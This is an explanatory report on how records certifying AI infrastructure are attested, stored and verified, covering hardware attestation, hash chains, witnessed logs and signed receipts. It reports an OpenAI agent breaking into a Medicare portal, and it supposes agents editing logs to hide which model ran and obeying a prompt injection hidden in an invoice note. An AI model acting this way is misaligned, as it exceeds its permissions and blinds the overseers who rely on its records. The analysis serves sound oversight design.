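# Independent custody and attestation of the measurements used to certify AI infrastructure

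## What is measured when AI infrastructure is certified, and who holds the results?

AI infrastructure is the hardware and software used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. It consists of specialised processors (AI chips, most of them graphics processing units, or GPUs), the data centres that house and power them, and the programs that load a model and pass it requests. Governments, customers and business partners want assurance about what happens there. Certification provides it by having someone vouch that a claim about the machines is true. Such claims depend on records, which the company that runs the machines usually makes and keeps. Independent custody means that somebody else holds those records. Engineers use "attestation" to mean a signed report from a chip about the state of the machine it sits in.

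Suppose a company with 1,000 AI chips tells a regulator that in June those chips ran only model M, which the regulator had approved. The company is the operator, which runs the infrastructure and makes the claim being checked. The regulator is the relying party, which will act on the answer, perhaps by renewing a licence. A customer or a treaty partner could also be a relying party. A verifier checks the evidence, and a custodian holds the records and controls who can read, change or delete them. One organisation can fill several of these roles. For example, an operator that searches its own files and reports the findings to the regulator is also the verifier and the custodian.

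### The claims and the readings behind them

Behind each claim stands a record of some event or a reading, meaning a value that an instrument or counter reports. Certification of AI infrastructure deals with six kinds of claim:

- Which chips these are, and where. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. One useful reading is latency: a signal cannot outrun light, so the time that a server takes to answer sets a limit on its distance from the questioner.
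- How much computing the operator used. The readings are chip utilisation or power draw, from which an analyst estimates the number of operations.
- Which model ran. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets a minimum for the related claim that a deployed agent is the documented one: the identifiers in the run record, including the model's, must match those in force.
- What an AI agent did, an agent being a program in which a model takes actions such as calling other software. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes a record that lists the action, the person or policy that authorised it, the inputs and the outcome.
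- Whether the machine is in a secure state. Here the record is a fingerprint of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts it, which a checker compares with the manufacturer's published value.
- How much power the site draws. The reading comes from a meter or from sensors in the server.

A single measurement, such as power draw, can support several claims, but no measurement settles a claim without further inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that locating a data centre is far from knowing what goes on inside it. Similarly, a chip's address doesn't identify the customer who rents it over a network.

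### Four stages of a record

A record passes through four stages before anyone acts on it. An instrument or program produces it, someone stores it, someone evaluates it against a rule or an expected value, and someone reports the outcome.

In a plain self-report the operator controls all of them. For the June claim, the operator's scheduling software records the chip, the time and the name of the model whenever a job starts, and the records go into the operator's own storage. In July the operator's staff search them for any model name other than M, then send the regulator a letter, which is all the regulator sees.

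Traditional operational logs give an outsider little more evidence, because they carry no cryptographic guarantee of where they came from or whether they are complete (He and Yu, 2026, *Agent-Native Telemetry*). Bringing in outside testers does not necessarily change this. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a grading scheme for audits and describes a case that would score zero on it. A British public-sector team could follow the government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, bring in independent testers, and lower its risk score while the operator could still rewrite the preserved logs.

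Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service from the chipmaker NVIDIA, divides the work differently. As NVIDIA describes it, the customer installs a small program on each server, which collects power, temperature, utilisation and error readings and streams them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The program also collects fingerprints of each GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. A second NVIDIA service compares the fingerprints with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The customer sees the result on a dashboard and can download it as a report. The checks run daily or on demand, but only on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper chips, the service collects readings but does not run the checks.

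On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use this tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The company said the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the location check is based on server telemetry and communications latency. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did not give a start date or the precise method the audits would use.

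This moves storage and evaluation from the operator to the chip's manufacturer. That is probably independent enough for a customer worried about faulty hardware. An export-control official has more reason to hesitate, because the manufacturer earns money from the chips and Congress is asking how some of them reached China. The collecting program is also still on the operator's server. The integrity check covers only firmware and configuration, so the operator with 1,000 chips could pass it every day in June while running something other than M.

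Independent custody means moving one or more of the four stages out of the operator's hands, and the choice of stage determines which problems it can prevent. Sokolov compares the operator's log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder. The manufacturer seals the recorder and an outside investigator opens it, so its value does not depend on the crew's word. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes moving the storage stage to a public registry of AI agents that is independent of every operator and deployer, so that a government need not take a vendor's word about the vendor's own agents. Such a registry stops an operator from quietly editing an old entry, but it does not prevent false entries from being submitted.

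### The roles in remote attestation

Engineers already have a vocabulary for dividing up this work. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the technical specifications of the internet, set it out in RFC 9334. In that document Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the following roles among others:

- The attester, typically a device, produces evidence about itself. In the example each of the 1,000 chips, with the server around it, is an attester.
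- The verifier appraises that evidence under a policy and issues an attestation result.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision.
- The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester is able to collect and sign evidence properly.
- The reference value provider, often the manufacturer again, supplies the values that the evidence ought to match.

The attester is the machine, and the operator is the company that owns it. Hardware attestation is useful only if the machine can produce a report that its owner cannot forge. For this reason, the IETF document says that in many cases the owner of a device should not be able to extract its signing keys. The root of trust, usually a key inside the chip, is the component that must be trustworthy for everything else to be reliable.

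Sokolov credits this architecture with separating roles that a self-report combines. The diagram does show separate roles, but Birkholz and colleagues state that one entity may take on several at once and that the combination of roles and entities "can be arbitrary". In Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA is the endorser, reference value provider and verifier. An operator could run its own verifier and still conform to the architecture, so whoever sets the terms of the check has to require the separation.

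The architecture also has no custodian, because it describes how evidence travels but not who keeps it afterwards. It has two main patterns. In the "passport" pattern, the attester sends evidence to the verifier, receives a result and presents it to relying parties. In the "background-check" pattern, the attester sends evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier it has chosen and receives the result directly. Storage hardly matters for a claim about a single moment, such as whether to admit a laptop to a network, but the June claim needs stored evidence because it covers thirty days and the regulator may not ask about it until September.

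### Two words with two meanings

In law and accounting, an "attestation" is a statement by a person or company that something is true, while in computing it is a signed report from a device. The Chip Security Act involves both senses. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would accept facility inspections, "company attestations" or location signals from the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) describes the company attestations as sworn statements, and cites MIT Technology Review's judgement that the chip's signal is the hardest of the three to evade. A company is legally liable for its sworn statement, whereas a chip's report is backed by a cryptographic key. Below, "self-attestation" means a party's statement that it complies, and "hardware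 attestation" means the chip's report.

"Measurement" also has two meanings. Baker and colleagues use it for physical quantities that sensors record, such as power use, while Birkholz and colleagues use it for computing a fingerprint of code. In this report, a "reading" is a sensor's output, such as a power meter's, and a "software measurement" is the fingerprint of the code and configuration loaded on a machine. Even a perfect software measurement of a server doesn't show how hard the server worked.

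### Hash, commitment, signature and nonce

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any length. The common SHA-256 function produces a hash of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. If the regulator holds the hash of model M, it can check whether a file is M without keeping a copy of M.

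A commitment uses a hash to fix a record now and reveal it later. On 1 July the operator computes c = H(s ‖ r), where H is the hash function, s is a long random string, r is the June log and ‖ means joined end to end. The operator gives c to the regulator and keeps r and s. If a dispute arises in September, the operator hands over r and s, and the regulator recomputes the hash and compares the result with c. If the log has been edited since 1 July, the two will not match. The random string stops the regulator from guessing the content of a short or predictable record by hashing every likely version. The commitment cannot detect anything the operator falsified before making it.

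A signer computes a digital signature from a record and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. Sokolov notes that a signature from the operator's software shows which key signed the record but not what software was running.

A nonce is an unpredictable number that the verifier sends with its request and the attester must include in what it signs. It lets the verifier know that the signing took place after the request, so an operator can't record one good report and resend it every day. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be older than the signature, so the signer is partly responsible for freshness.

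Sokolov combined a hash, a signature and a nonce on one workstation, using a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores and signs software measurements. The signed report covered a stand-in hash for the model, and he bound it to a fresh nonce and the hash of an agent's recorded outcome. A report from the expected state passed. When he changed the model's hash, the signature remained valid but the comparison with the reference value failed. An old report sent in answer to a new nonce failed as stale, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine report also failed. The experiment shows that the parts work together, but it is only weak evidence of security against a real operator, because the chip was emulated and he never computed the model's hash from an actual model file.

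### What would convince an outsider about June?

The word "only" makes the operator's claim hard to support, because the claim covers every chip for every hour of June. For 1,000 chips, that is 720,000 chip-hours. A record that M ran on one chip at noon on 9 June supports a small part of the claim, and however many such records there are, something else could have run in an hour they don't cover. A record's coverage is how much of what happened it describes, which is separate from whether anyone altered the record. For claims that an agent follows a policy, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* has a sensible rule for gaps. If a required field is absent, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than a pass.

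Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of computing. For June, checking declared use means establishing whether the work the operator reports as M really was M, and whether M has the properties for which the regulator approved it. Checking undeclared use means establishing whether the reported work accounts for all use of the 1,000 chips, and whether the operator has other, hidden chips. Strictly, the operator's statement doesn't cover hidden chips, but a regulator would still care about them, because the operator could keep its word about the first building and run whatever it liked in a second.

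An operator that wants to cheat will do it where the checks are weakest. If the checks on three of these questions would each catch cheating nine times in ten, and the check on the fourth only two times in ten, the chance of catching a well-informed cheat is two in ten. Baker and colleagues add that this rule of thumb does not account for small violations spread over several places. Small violations are hard to detect in any case, since a method with a one per cent margin of error could miss 7,200 chip-hours in June, the same as ten chips running a forbidden model all month. Their analysis concerns thousands of chips over several months, partly because it is hard to tell small violations from noise by sampling and estimation.

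The regulator would like a record of the model on each chip for every hour of June, made by an instrument that the operator could not reprogram and held by a custodian with no interest in changing it. It would also want that record compared with M's hash by a verifier it has reason to believe. Baker and colleagues thought in July 2025 that states could eventually get evidence of about this strength from chips, from devices attached to them and from the people who work with them. Many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack, and the researchers expected that the technical checks could be circumvented until that work was done. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections could start sooner, but their effectiveness would depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

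## What has to be trusted when an operator reports on itself?

Suppose the regulator in the June example has only the operator's letter. To rely on it, the regulator has to accept five things about how it came about, and an honest operator could be wrong about any of them.

The instrument's reading must be correct. If the scheduling software copies the model's name from the job request, a job that runs a different model but is submitted under the name M is logged as M, and only a hash of the file the chip loaded would reveal the difference. Readings from the chip itself aren't necessarily more reliable, because an operator with full control of a server can forge the chip's counter values.

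The instrument must also have recorded everything relevant. Scheduling software, for example, records only the jobs that pass through it, so an engineer who logs in to a server directly and starts a program leaves no entry.

The log must not have changed between June and the search in July. A routine script that deletes old entries to save disk space can do as much damage as deliberate editing.

The letter must leave nothing out. The operator's staff choose which files to search, and they might skip forty chips used for testing because they don't think of those as production machines. Disclosure can also harm the operator. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that a firm that documents the limitations of its systems gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of its weaknesses. A risk that the firm recorded and did not fix can hurt it more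 than one it never acknowledged, while a competitor that discloses little avoids these harms.

Finally, the report must arrive while it is still useful. If another model ran on 3 June, a regulator that receives the report in July can impose a fine but cannot stop the run.

### Five ways a record can be false

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* lists five ways in which someone can falsify a record of an AI agent's work. One of the parties on the list is the provider, the company that supplies the model or agent and keeps its logs. Suppose that the developer of M supplies the software that runs it, and that this software writes a log on the operator's servers and sends a copy to the developer each night. The June record could go wrong as follows:

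1. The agent edits it. The operator lets an AI agent schedule jobs. The agent starts a job on another model and then deletes the entry or writes "M" in it. Nobody at the company need know.
2. The operator edits it. On 9 June an engineer with administrator rights changes a model name before the nightly copy leaves the building.
3. The provider rewrites it later. In August, when the regulator starts asking questions, the developer alters the copy it has stored.
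4. The provider fabricates it at the start. The developer's software writes "M" for every job, whatever model the chip loaded, so there was never a true version of the record.
5. Someone compromises the root of trust. A thief extracts the signing key from a chip, or the chip's manufacturer misuses its own keys, and signs a report that M was loaded when it was not.

The regulator could not detect any of these if it had only the letter. If the operator had also handed over a commitment to the developer's copy on 1 July, the regulator could detect the change in August, but not the engineer's edit or the developer's dishonest software, because both had already affected the log in June. Detecting those requires evidence created closer to the event, such as a receipt that an outside party signs at the time, or hardware attestation of the program that writes the log. The paper turns this list into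 a scale for grading evidence, and even evidence of the top grade does not reveal a compromised root of trust.

### Checks that a component runs on itself

The software that continuously checks an operator's compliance is often part of what the regulator wants checked. Some operators would cite this software as the reason they don't rely on letters.

A policy engine is a program that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules, then allows or blocks it. Suppose that in June the engine handled 50,000 requests, blocked 20 and reported no violations. If the agent had found a direct route to a database and sent it another 10,000 commands, the engine's report would be the same, because those commands never reached the engine. The report covers only the requests the engine received, and it cannot show whether those were all the actions the agent took.

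*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design in which every action that an enforcement point admits carries a verified authorisation. Goujon considers this guaranteed by the system's structure, provided that the enforcement point works correctly and sits on every path by which an agent can act, the keys are intact, and the action carried out is the same as the one verified. He treats keeping all agent actions within the log and the authorisation path only as a design target, which future work has to validate. The book is conceptual and reports no measurements, so it does not show how often real systems meet the target.

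An operator can test whether every command passes through the policy engine by comparing counts. If the database recorded 60,000 commands in June and the policy engine recorded 50,000, 10,000 bypassed the engine. The test's reliability depends on how separate the two counts are, because an operator who administers both machines can make the counts agree.

The circularity is worse when an agent reports on its own judgement. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes an agent that matches invoices with purchase orders, flags exceptions, and writes a monthly statement about its own controls. A supplier hides an instruction in a note on an invoice, and the agent obeys it and suppresses an exception. The agent's monthly statement will also omit the exception unless the agent notices what it missed the first time. The paper also describes how a software package can silently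 load a reduced set of rules while its name and version number stay the same. A self-report that lists installed safeguards, as many do, would still look normal.

In any self-report, as Sokolov observes, the party giving the evidence is also the party under suspicion. Signing the record does not remove this circularity, because the signatures would still be valid after someone swapped model M for another.

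Self-run checks still catch ordinary mistakes that leave the checker working, such as a job request with a misspelt model name, and these are probably more common than fraud. But the checks are a poor defence against a fault or a person that also affects the checker.

### Integrity and coverage

A record with perfect integrity, meaning that nobody has altered or fabricated any of it, can still mislead if its coverage is poor.

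*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* illustrates the difference with figures that Certisyn, a provider of verification infrastructure, published about its own system. Certisyn's software had made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public addresses and hashed the responses, so that later changes would show. The company had to exclude 82 of the addresses because the software might have read only part of the response. In 74 cases the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most that the software would read. In the other eight, the software cut off a compressed stream at the limit, and the data then expanded beyond it. The hash of a truncated response is correct, but it is evidence only about the part that the software read. That would remain true even if the company signed the hash, a witness co-signed it, and anyone could confirm years later that it hadn't changed.

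Certisyn's other figure concerns 298 pages whose hash changed between observations. In 294 of them the number of bytes stayed the same, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed almost 99 per cent of the changes. This result depends less on how much the software read than on which property a check compares. It applies directly to June, because a copy of M retrained for a forbidden purpose will normally have the same file size as M.

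Certisyn self-reported these figures and has a commercial interest in the subject. It has disclosed to the IETF that it holds, or has applied for, a patent related to its "Attestation Reconciliation Protocol". The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because one truncated page with a valid hash is enough to establish it.

The remedy that Certisyn proposed, and that the audit paper adopted, is for every important record to carry a statement of its scope. The statement has three fields: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer excluded, with a reason for each kind of exclusion. For June it might read:

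- The collector ran without interruption from midnight at the start of 1 June to midnight at the end of 30 June.
- The population is 1,000 chips, which the operator lists by serial number.
- Twelve chips are excluded from 3 to 9 June, when they were out for repair.

The exclusion removes 2,016 of the 720,000 chip-hours. Under the paper's rule, a record without such a statement supports conclusions only about what was directly observed.

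The operator writes the scope statement, so it needs checking too, perhaps against the repair invoices. Even so, the statement makes omission harder. An operator that wants to hide forty test chips must either state a population of 960, which the regulator can compare with the 1,000 in the original claim, or list the forty as excluded and explain why.

### Coal plants and token counts

There is good evidence from outside AI that instruments can mislead when the party they measure also runs them. China required coal power plants to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide by July 2014. Sensors in the plants' chimneys, called continuous emissions monitoring systems, reported concentrations of the gas. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these reports with satellite measurements, which the plants could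 not influence. According to the trade site I-Connect007, the study used monthly averages from 256 plants in four provinces, starting eight months before the deadline.

The plants' monitors showed a fall of 13.9 per cent after the deadline, and the satellite data showed a fall about half as large on average. One would expect a smaller fall in the satellite data even if every plant reported honestly, because a satellite measures all the gas in the air over an area, including gas from factories and household stoves. The gap alone therefore doesn't mean that the plants invented half of their improvement.

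It is more troubling that the two sources agreed only weakly in the "key regions" that faced the toughest new limits. MIT Technology Review's *Smog patrol* reports that where the limit was 50 milligrams per cubic metre, the researchers found no evidence that the two corresponded. They suggested that pressure to comply may have given plant managers a reason to falsify or omit data. The study did not catch any particular plant doing this, and Karplus called it real progress that China collects and shares the monitors' data. But if the explanation is right, self-reports are least accurate where the rule is hardest to meet. A regulator that found operators' reports about model M accurate in an ordinary month would learn little about their accuracy in a month when running something else was worth a lot of money.

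For AI, the evidence so far is about incentives. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers commonly charge a fixed price per token. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might generate "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much, while the customer would see the same word.

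A provider paid per token has an incentive to over-report how many it generated. Let r be the price of a token and c the cost of generating one. A provider that generates k tokens and reports them honestly earns (r − c)k. If it reports a larger number m, it earns rm − ck, which is r(m − k) more, because it still only bears the cost of generating k tokens. Splitting the same text into more tokens takes no extra GPU work, so the difference is nearly all profit.

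More disclosure helps somewhat. If a provider showed customers the probabilities from which the model chose each token, a customer could challenge a split that the model would almost never produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that a cheating provider then cannot expect to find the longest plausible split in a practical amount of computing time. But they also wrote a faster algorithm that finds plausible splits at least as long as the true one, and in experiments with models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, it could bring in more money than it cost to run.

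They recommend charging by the character instead. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it, and the customer can count them. They prove that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes the incentive. This works when the customer can see the text, so it would not help with the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering, where a provider could add tokens that no customer reads. The paper shows that overcharging would be profitable and hard to detect, but it contains no evidence that any provider has done it.

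Whether an operator is tempted to overstate or understate a number depends on how the number is used. An operator that bills by the token gains from a high count, but if the regulator capped its computing, it would gain from a low one. It would make sense for the regulator to ask for the figures behind customers' bills, because the operator would lose revenue by understating those.

### OpenAI's notice to Australia

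An accurate report can still fail because it comes late. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal AI agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

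OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company described as billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The email came 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

The delay before August arose because OpenAI had not examined evidence it already held, and nobody there recognised what the agent had done until a later review. The delay after that arose because OpenAI did not disclose what it had found, so better logging would not have shortened it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and admitted that the company's response was "not good enough" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian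 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). He said that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information was partial, and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

The government was also slow. Services Australia's security staff didn't see the email until almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials didn't hear of the incident for nine days. A duty to report quickly achieves little if the report goes to an inbox that someone checks once a day.

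In the email, OpenAI also asked the agency to take a good deal on trust. It wrote that its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information. By 15 September, Services Australia's own penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, had confirmed that the vulnerability existed. It is harder to confirm what the agent took by exploiting it. The agency could search its own server logs, but OpenAI's records probably held the fullest account of the agent's actions, and OpenAI had offered to provide supporting evidence from those records.

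### When a self-report is enough

The Medicare case also supports self-reporting. Services Australia's investigation began with OpenAI's email, and no outsider could have searched billions of the company's internal runs. Operators generally know far more about their machines than anyone else. An outside instrument might detect that a group of chips drew unusual power on June 9, but the operator could say which team submitted the job and what it was for.

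Self-reports are also cheap. The operator already keeps logs to run its business, so a regulator can ask for detail about all 1,000 chips without sending inspectors or installing equipment. The operator doesn't have to give outsiders access to its trade secrets either.

The law can also punish a false statement. Suppose that running another model in June was worth $2 million to the operator and that the penalty for lying about it is $20 million. Lying would lose the operator money on average if the chance of discovery were above ten per cent. With only the letter, discovery depends on a leak or a whistleblower, and the chance may well be lower than that. Even a modest independent check can raise it considerably. If the other model ran on 50 of the 1,000 chips, and the regulator could reliably establish what had run on 20 chips that it picked at random, there would be nearly a two-in-three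 chance that its sample included at least one of the 50. A detailed self-report makes such a check more useful because it gives the regulator a specific statement about each chip to test.

A self-report alone is probably enough when the operator has little to gain from lying, or when the relying party can check the important number for itself, as a customer can by counting characters. A company that rents chips and wants to know which ones are overheating can usually accept the operator's temperature log, since both want working chips. A self-report can also be enough when a court has jurisdiction over the operator and money would compensate for the harm.

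If the regulator restricted the chips to M because it considers other models dangerous, the threat of a penalty is a weak basis for trusting the June claim, because a fine in September would not undo what another model did in June. A treaty partner is in a worse position, because it usually can't take a foreign operator to court, and the operator's own government may want the violation to stay hidden.

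Honest operators also lose when nobody can check their reports. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons": buyers who can't distinguish good products from bad ones described in the same language discount every seller's claims equally. A firm that spends money on safety then can't charge more for it. The researchers also note that a company can shrink the teams that do this work without outsiders seeing much of it, and mention that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. They are arguing for independent certification, so they have a reason to stress these problems, but the point about staffing matters to anyone who relies on self-reports. An operator whose report was reliable last year may since have dismissed the people who checked it.

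## What do signed receipts and public logs prove?

The commitment that the operator hands over on 1 July fixes the June log as it stood that day, so someone could have edited the log during June. Signed receipts and public logs can shorten the period for undetected edits from a month to minutes or seconds. Suppose each of the 1,000 chips starts 1,000 jobs in June, and the operator's software writes one record per job containing the chip's serial number, the time and the hash of the model file. The June log then has 1,000,000 records.

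### Signed records and hash chains

If the software signs each record, an engineer who lacks the key can't change a model hash without invalidating the signature. But separate signatures don't reveal deletions. If someone removes the record of one forbidden job from a log of a million, the other 999,999 records still have valid signatures.

A hash chain links the records so that a deletion can be detected. For each record rₙ, the software computes a link hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ H(rₙ)), so each link is computed from the one before it. The last link, called the head, depends on every record and on their order. If someone alters record 400,000, its link and the 600,000 links after it change, so the head no longer matches the regulator's saved copy.

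Without that saved copy, the chain gives little protection, because anyone who holds the records can recompute a million links in a few seconds. Oswal and Cadeddu's company, Aurite AI, built a system that decides whether agents may act and keeps the decisions in a signed chain. Their paper, *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), acknowledges that an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again. The chain would not prevent this, but anyone who had kept an earlier export could prove it had happened.

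Chains are also slow to check. To show that record 400,000 belongs under the head, the operator has to supply the hashes of the 600,000 records after it, about 19 megabytes of data.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree needs much less data. For a log of eight records, the software hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, producing four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. Like the head of a chain, the root depends on every record.

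An inclusion proof shows that a record is under a particular root. For record 3, the proof consists of three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The regulator hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root it already holds. Nobody knows a practical way to find hashes that would produce the same root from a false record.

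Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of 1,000,000 records needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A billion records would need 30 hashes.

Suppose that in August the operator changes record 400,000 to hide a forbidden model. The record's own hash changes, and so do the 20 hashes above it, including the root. A regulator that saved the root on 1 July can detect the change by downloading the whole log and recomputing the root. If it only asks for proofs of a few hundred randomly chosen records, it will probably miss the change, because the operator can still prove the other 999,999 records against the old root.

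A log that grows every day has a new root every day, so the regulator also needs a consistency proof, which shows that today's log extends yesterday's. If the log had four records yesterday and has eight today, the proof is a single hash, the one for records 5 to 8. The regulator combines it with yesterday's root and should get today's root. For a log that grows from 500,000 to 1,000,000 records, the proof is about 20 hashes.

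### Two readers, two histories

A dishonest log keeper can pass all of these checks by keeping two logs, which engineers call equivocation. The log it shows the regulator has the hash of M in record 400,000, while the log it shows a treaty partner has the hash of another model there. Each log has its own root and inclusion proofs and grows consistently, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. They can expose it by comparing roots for the same log size, since two different roots signed by the same keeper prove misconduct.

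Readers may not know of each other, so some logs use witnesses. A witness stores the last root it signed and co-signs a new one only if the keeper supplies a valid consistency proof between them. An honest witness therefore never signs two conflicting roots. If readers accept a root only with signatures from four of five named witnesses, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If readers required only three signatures, one corrupt witness could be enough to get both roots accepted.

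Witnesses see roots and proofs but don't need to see the records. As a result, witnessing takes few resources and trade secrets stay private, but a co-signature is not evidence that any record is true.

### Who holds the signing key?

So far the operator's software has signed every record. If the software publishes the records promptly to a witnessed log, the operator can't edit or delete them later, but it could still have written false ones. A receipt signed by another party to the event is harder to fake, because the operator would need that party's key or cooperation.

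*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents by having the service that receives an agent's call sign a receipt for it. The paper compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which strangers' iPhones report the position of a lost tag in a form that only the tag's owner can decrypt.

Figuera compares his protocol, Sello, with seven other receipt systems for agents. In Agent Passport System, the agent signs. In Pipelock, a separate program beside the agent signs, and in AgentROA, a gateway under the operator's control signs receipts meant for a public log. Figuera concludes that none of the seven has receiver-side signing. That seems to understate what Signet does, because he also writes that it lets the called server sign its responses with its own key.

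For the June claim, the receiver could be an outside company that stores the operator's model files and signs a receipt containing the file's hash for every download. The operator then couldn't hide the download of another model by editing its own log. It could still load another model from a drive inside the building, which would produce no receipt. The receipts also wouldn't show whether a downloaded model was ever run.

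### How Sello works

Sello fits the question of what an agent did better than the question of which model ran. Suppose that a hospital has a purchasing agent hosted on the operator's chips, and that the agent orders supplies from a wholesaler. The hospital is what Figuera calls the owner. An order then goes as follows:

1. The agent carries an authorisation token, a signed file that contains the hospital's public encryption key and may list the logs to use.
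2. The agent presents the token with its order. The wholesaler checks the token's signature and accepts or refuses the order.
3. The wholesaler writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt to the hospital's key and signs the encrypted package with its own key.
4. The wholesaler submits the package to a public log with witnesses, which returns an inclusion proof.
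5. Later, the hospital computes the hash of the token and asks the log for every receipt labelled with it. The hospital checks each inclusion proof and signature, then decrypts the contents.

Encryption lets the wholesaler publish the receipt without revealing the order. The signed token includes the hospital's key. Otherwise, a compromised agent could give the wholesaler a different key, and the hospital would be unable to read its own receipts. Figuera searched existing token standards and found no earlier mechanism of this kind.

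Figuera's threat model lets the attacker control the agent, the operator's servers and the network path, read the whole log and submit anything to it. He assumes that the attacker does not have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key, and that at least one service the agent calls is honest. Sello also depends on the token's issuer, but he does not list this as an assumption. If the operator held the issuer's key, it could give the agent a token with a different encryption key, and the hospital would not find the receipts.

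A thief may also steal a service's key and backdate forged receipts. When Sello applies a revocation, it therefore uses the time the log added the entry and ignores the date inside the receipt. If a thief takes the wholesaler's key on 3 June and the wholesaler revokes it from 10 June, forgeries logged before 10 June still pass, but those logged from that date fail.

Signed receipts take little computing time or storage. On an Apple M2 laptop, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one, over ten runs of 1,000 receipts. The signed package takes 467 bytes regardless of the order's size, so a million would fill less than half a gigabyte. The hospital could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of processor time. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so the figures exclude the delay of reaching a real one. The tests measured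 only speed and did not include attacks on the system.

### What Sello misses

Sello's largest weakness is that it depends on services that have little reason to take part. Figuera writes that adoption in 2026 is zero. He suggests this could change through a law that requires receipts, payment systems that pay only services that issue them, or customers willing to pay more for them. The payment-system route looks the most practical to me in principle, since sellers already produce invoices, but no payment system has adopted it.

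An agent can also avoid leaving receipts by calling only services that don't issue them, or by doing damage without calling any service. The hospital would see an empty list, just as it would if the agent had been idle. Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which chosen services publish a receipt every few seconds whether or not the agent calls them, so that a gap in the receipts would be suspicious. He has not built it, and it would not reveal calls to services outside the chosen group.

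A single receipt does not protect against collusion, because a wholesaler that agrees with the operator to invent an order can give it a genuine signature. Figuera responds that a real action often involves several services, so an order signed by the wholesaler but not by the bank or the courier should raise doubts. He calls this an extra layer of defence and claims no cryptographic guarantee for it. It is also weak where one company provides all the services.

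The public log leaks some information too. Anyone can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts share a token, so without reading any orders, a competitor could count how often one agent ordered from the wholesaler.

### When does a record become durable?

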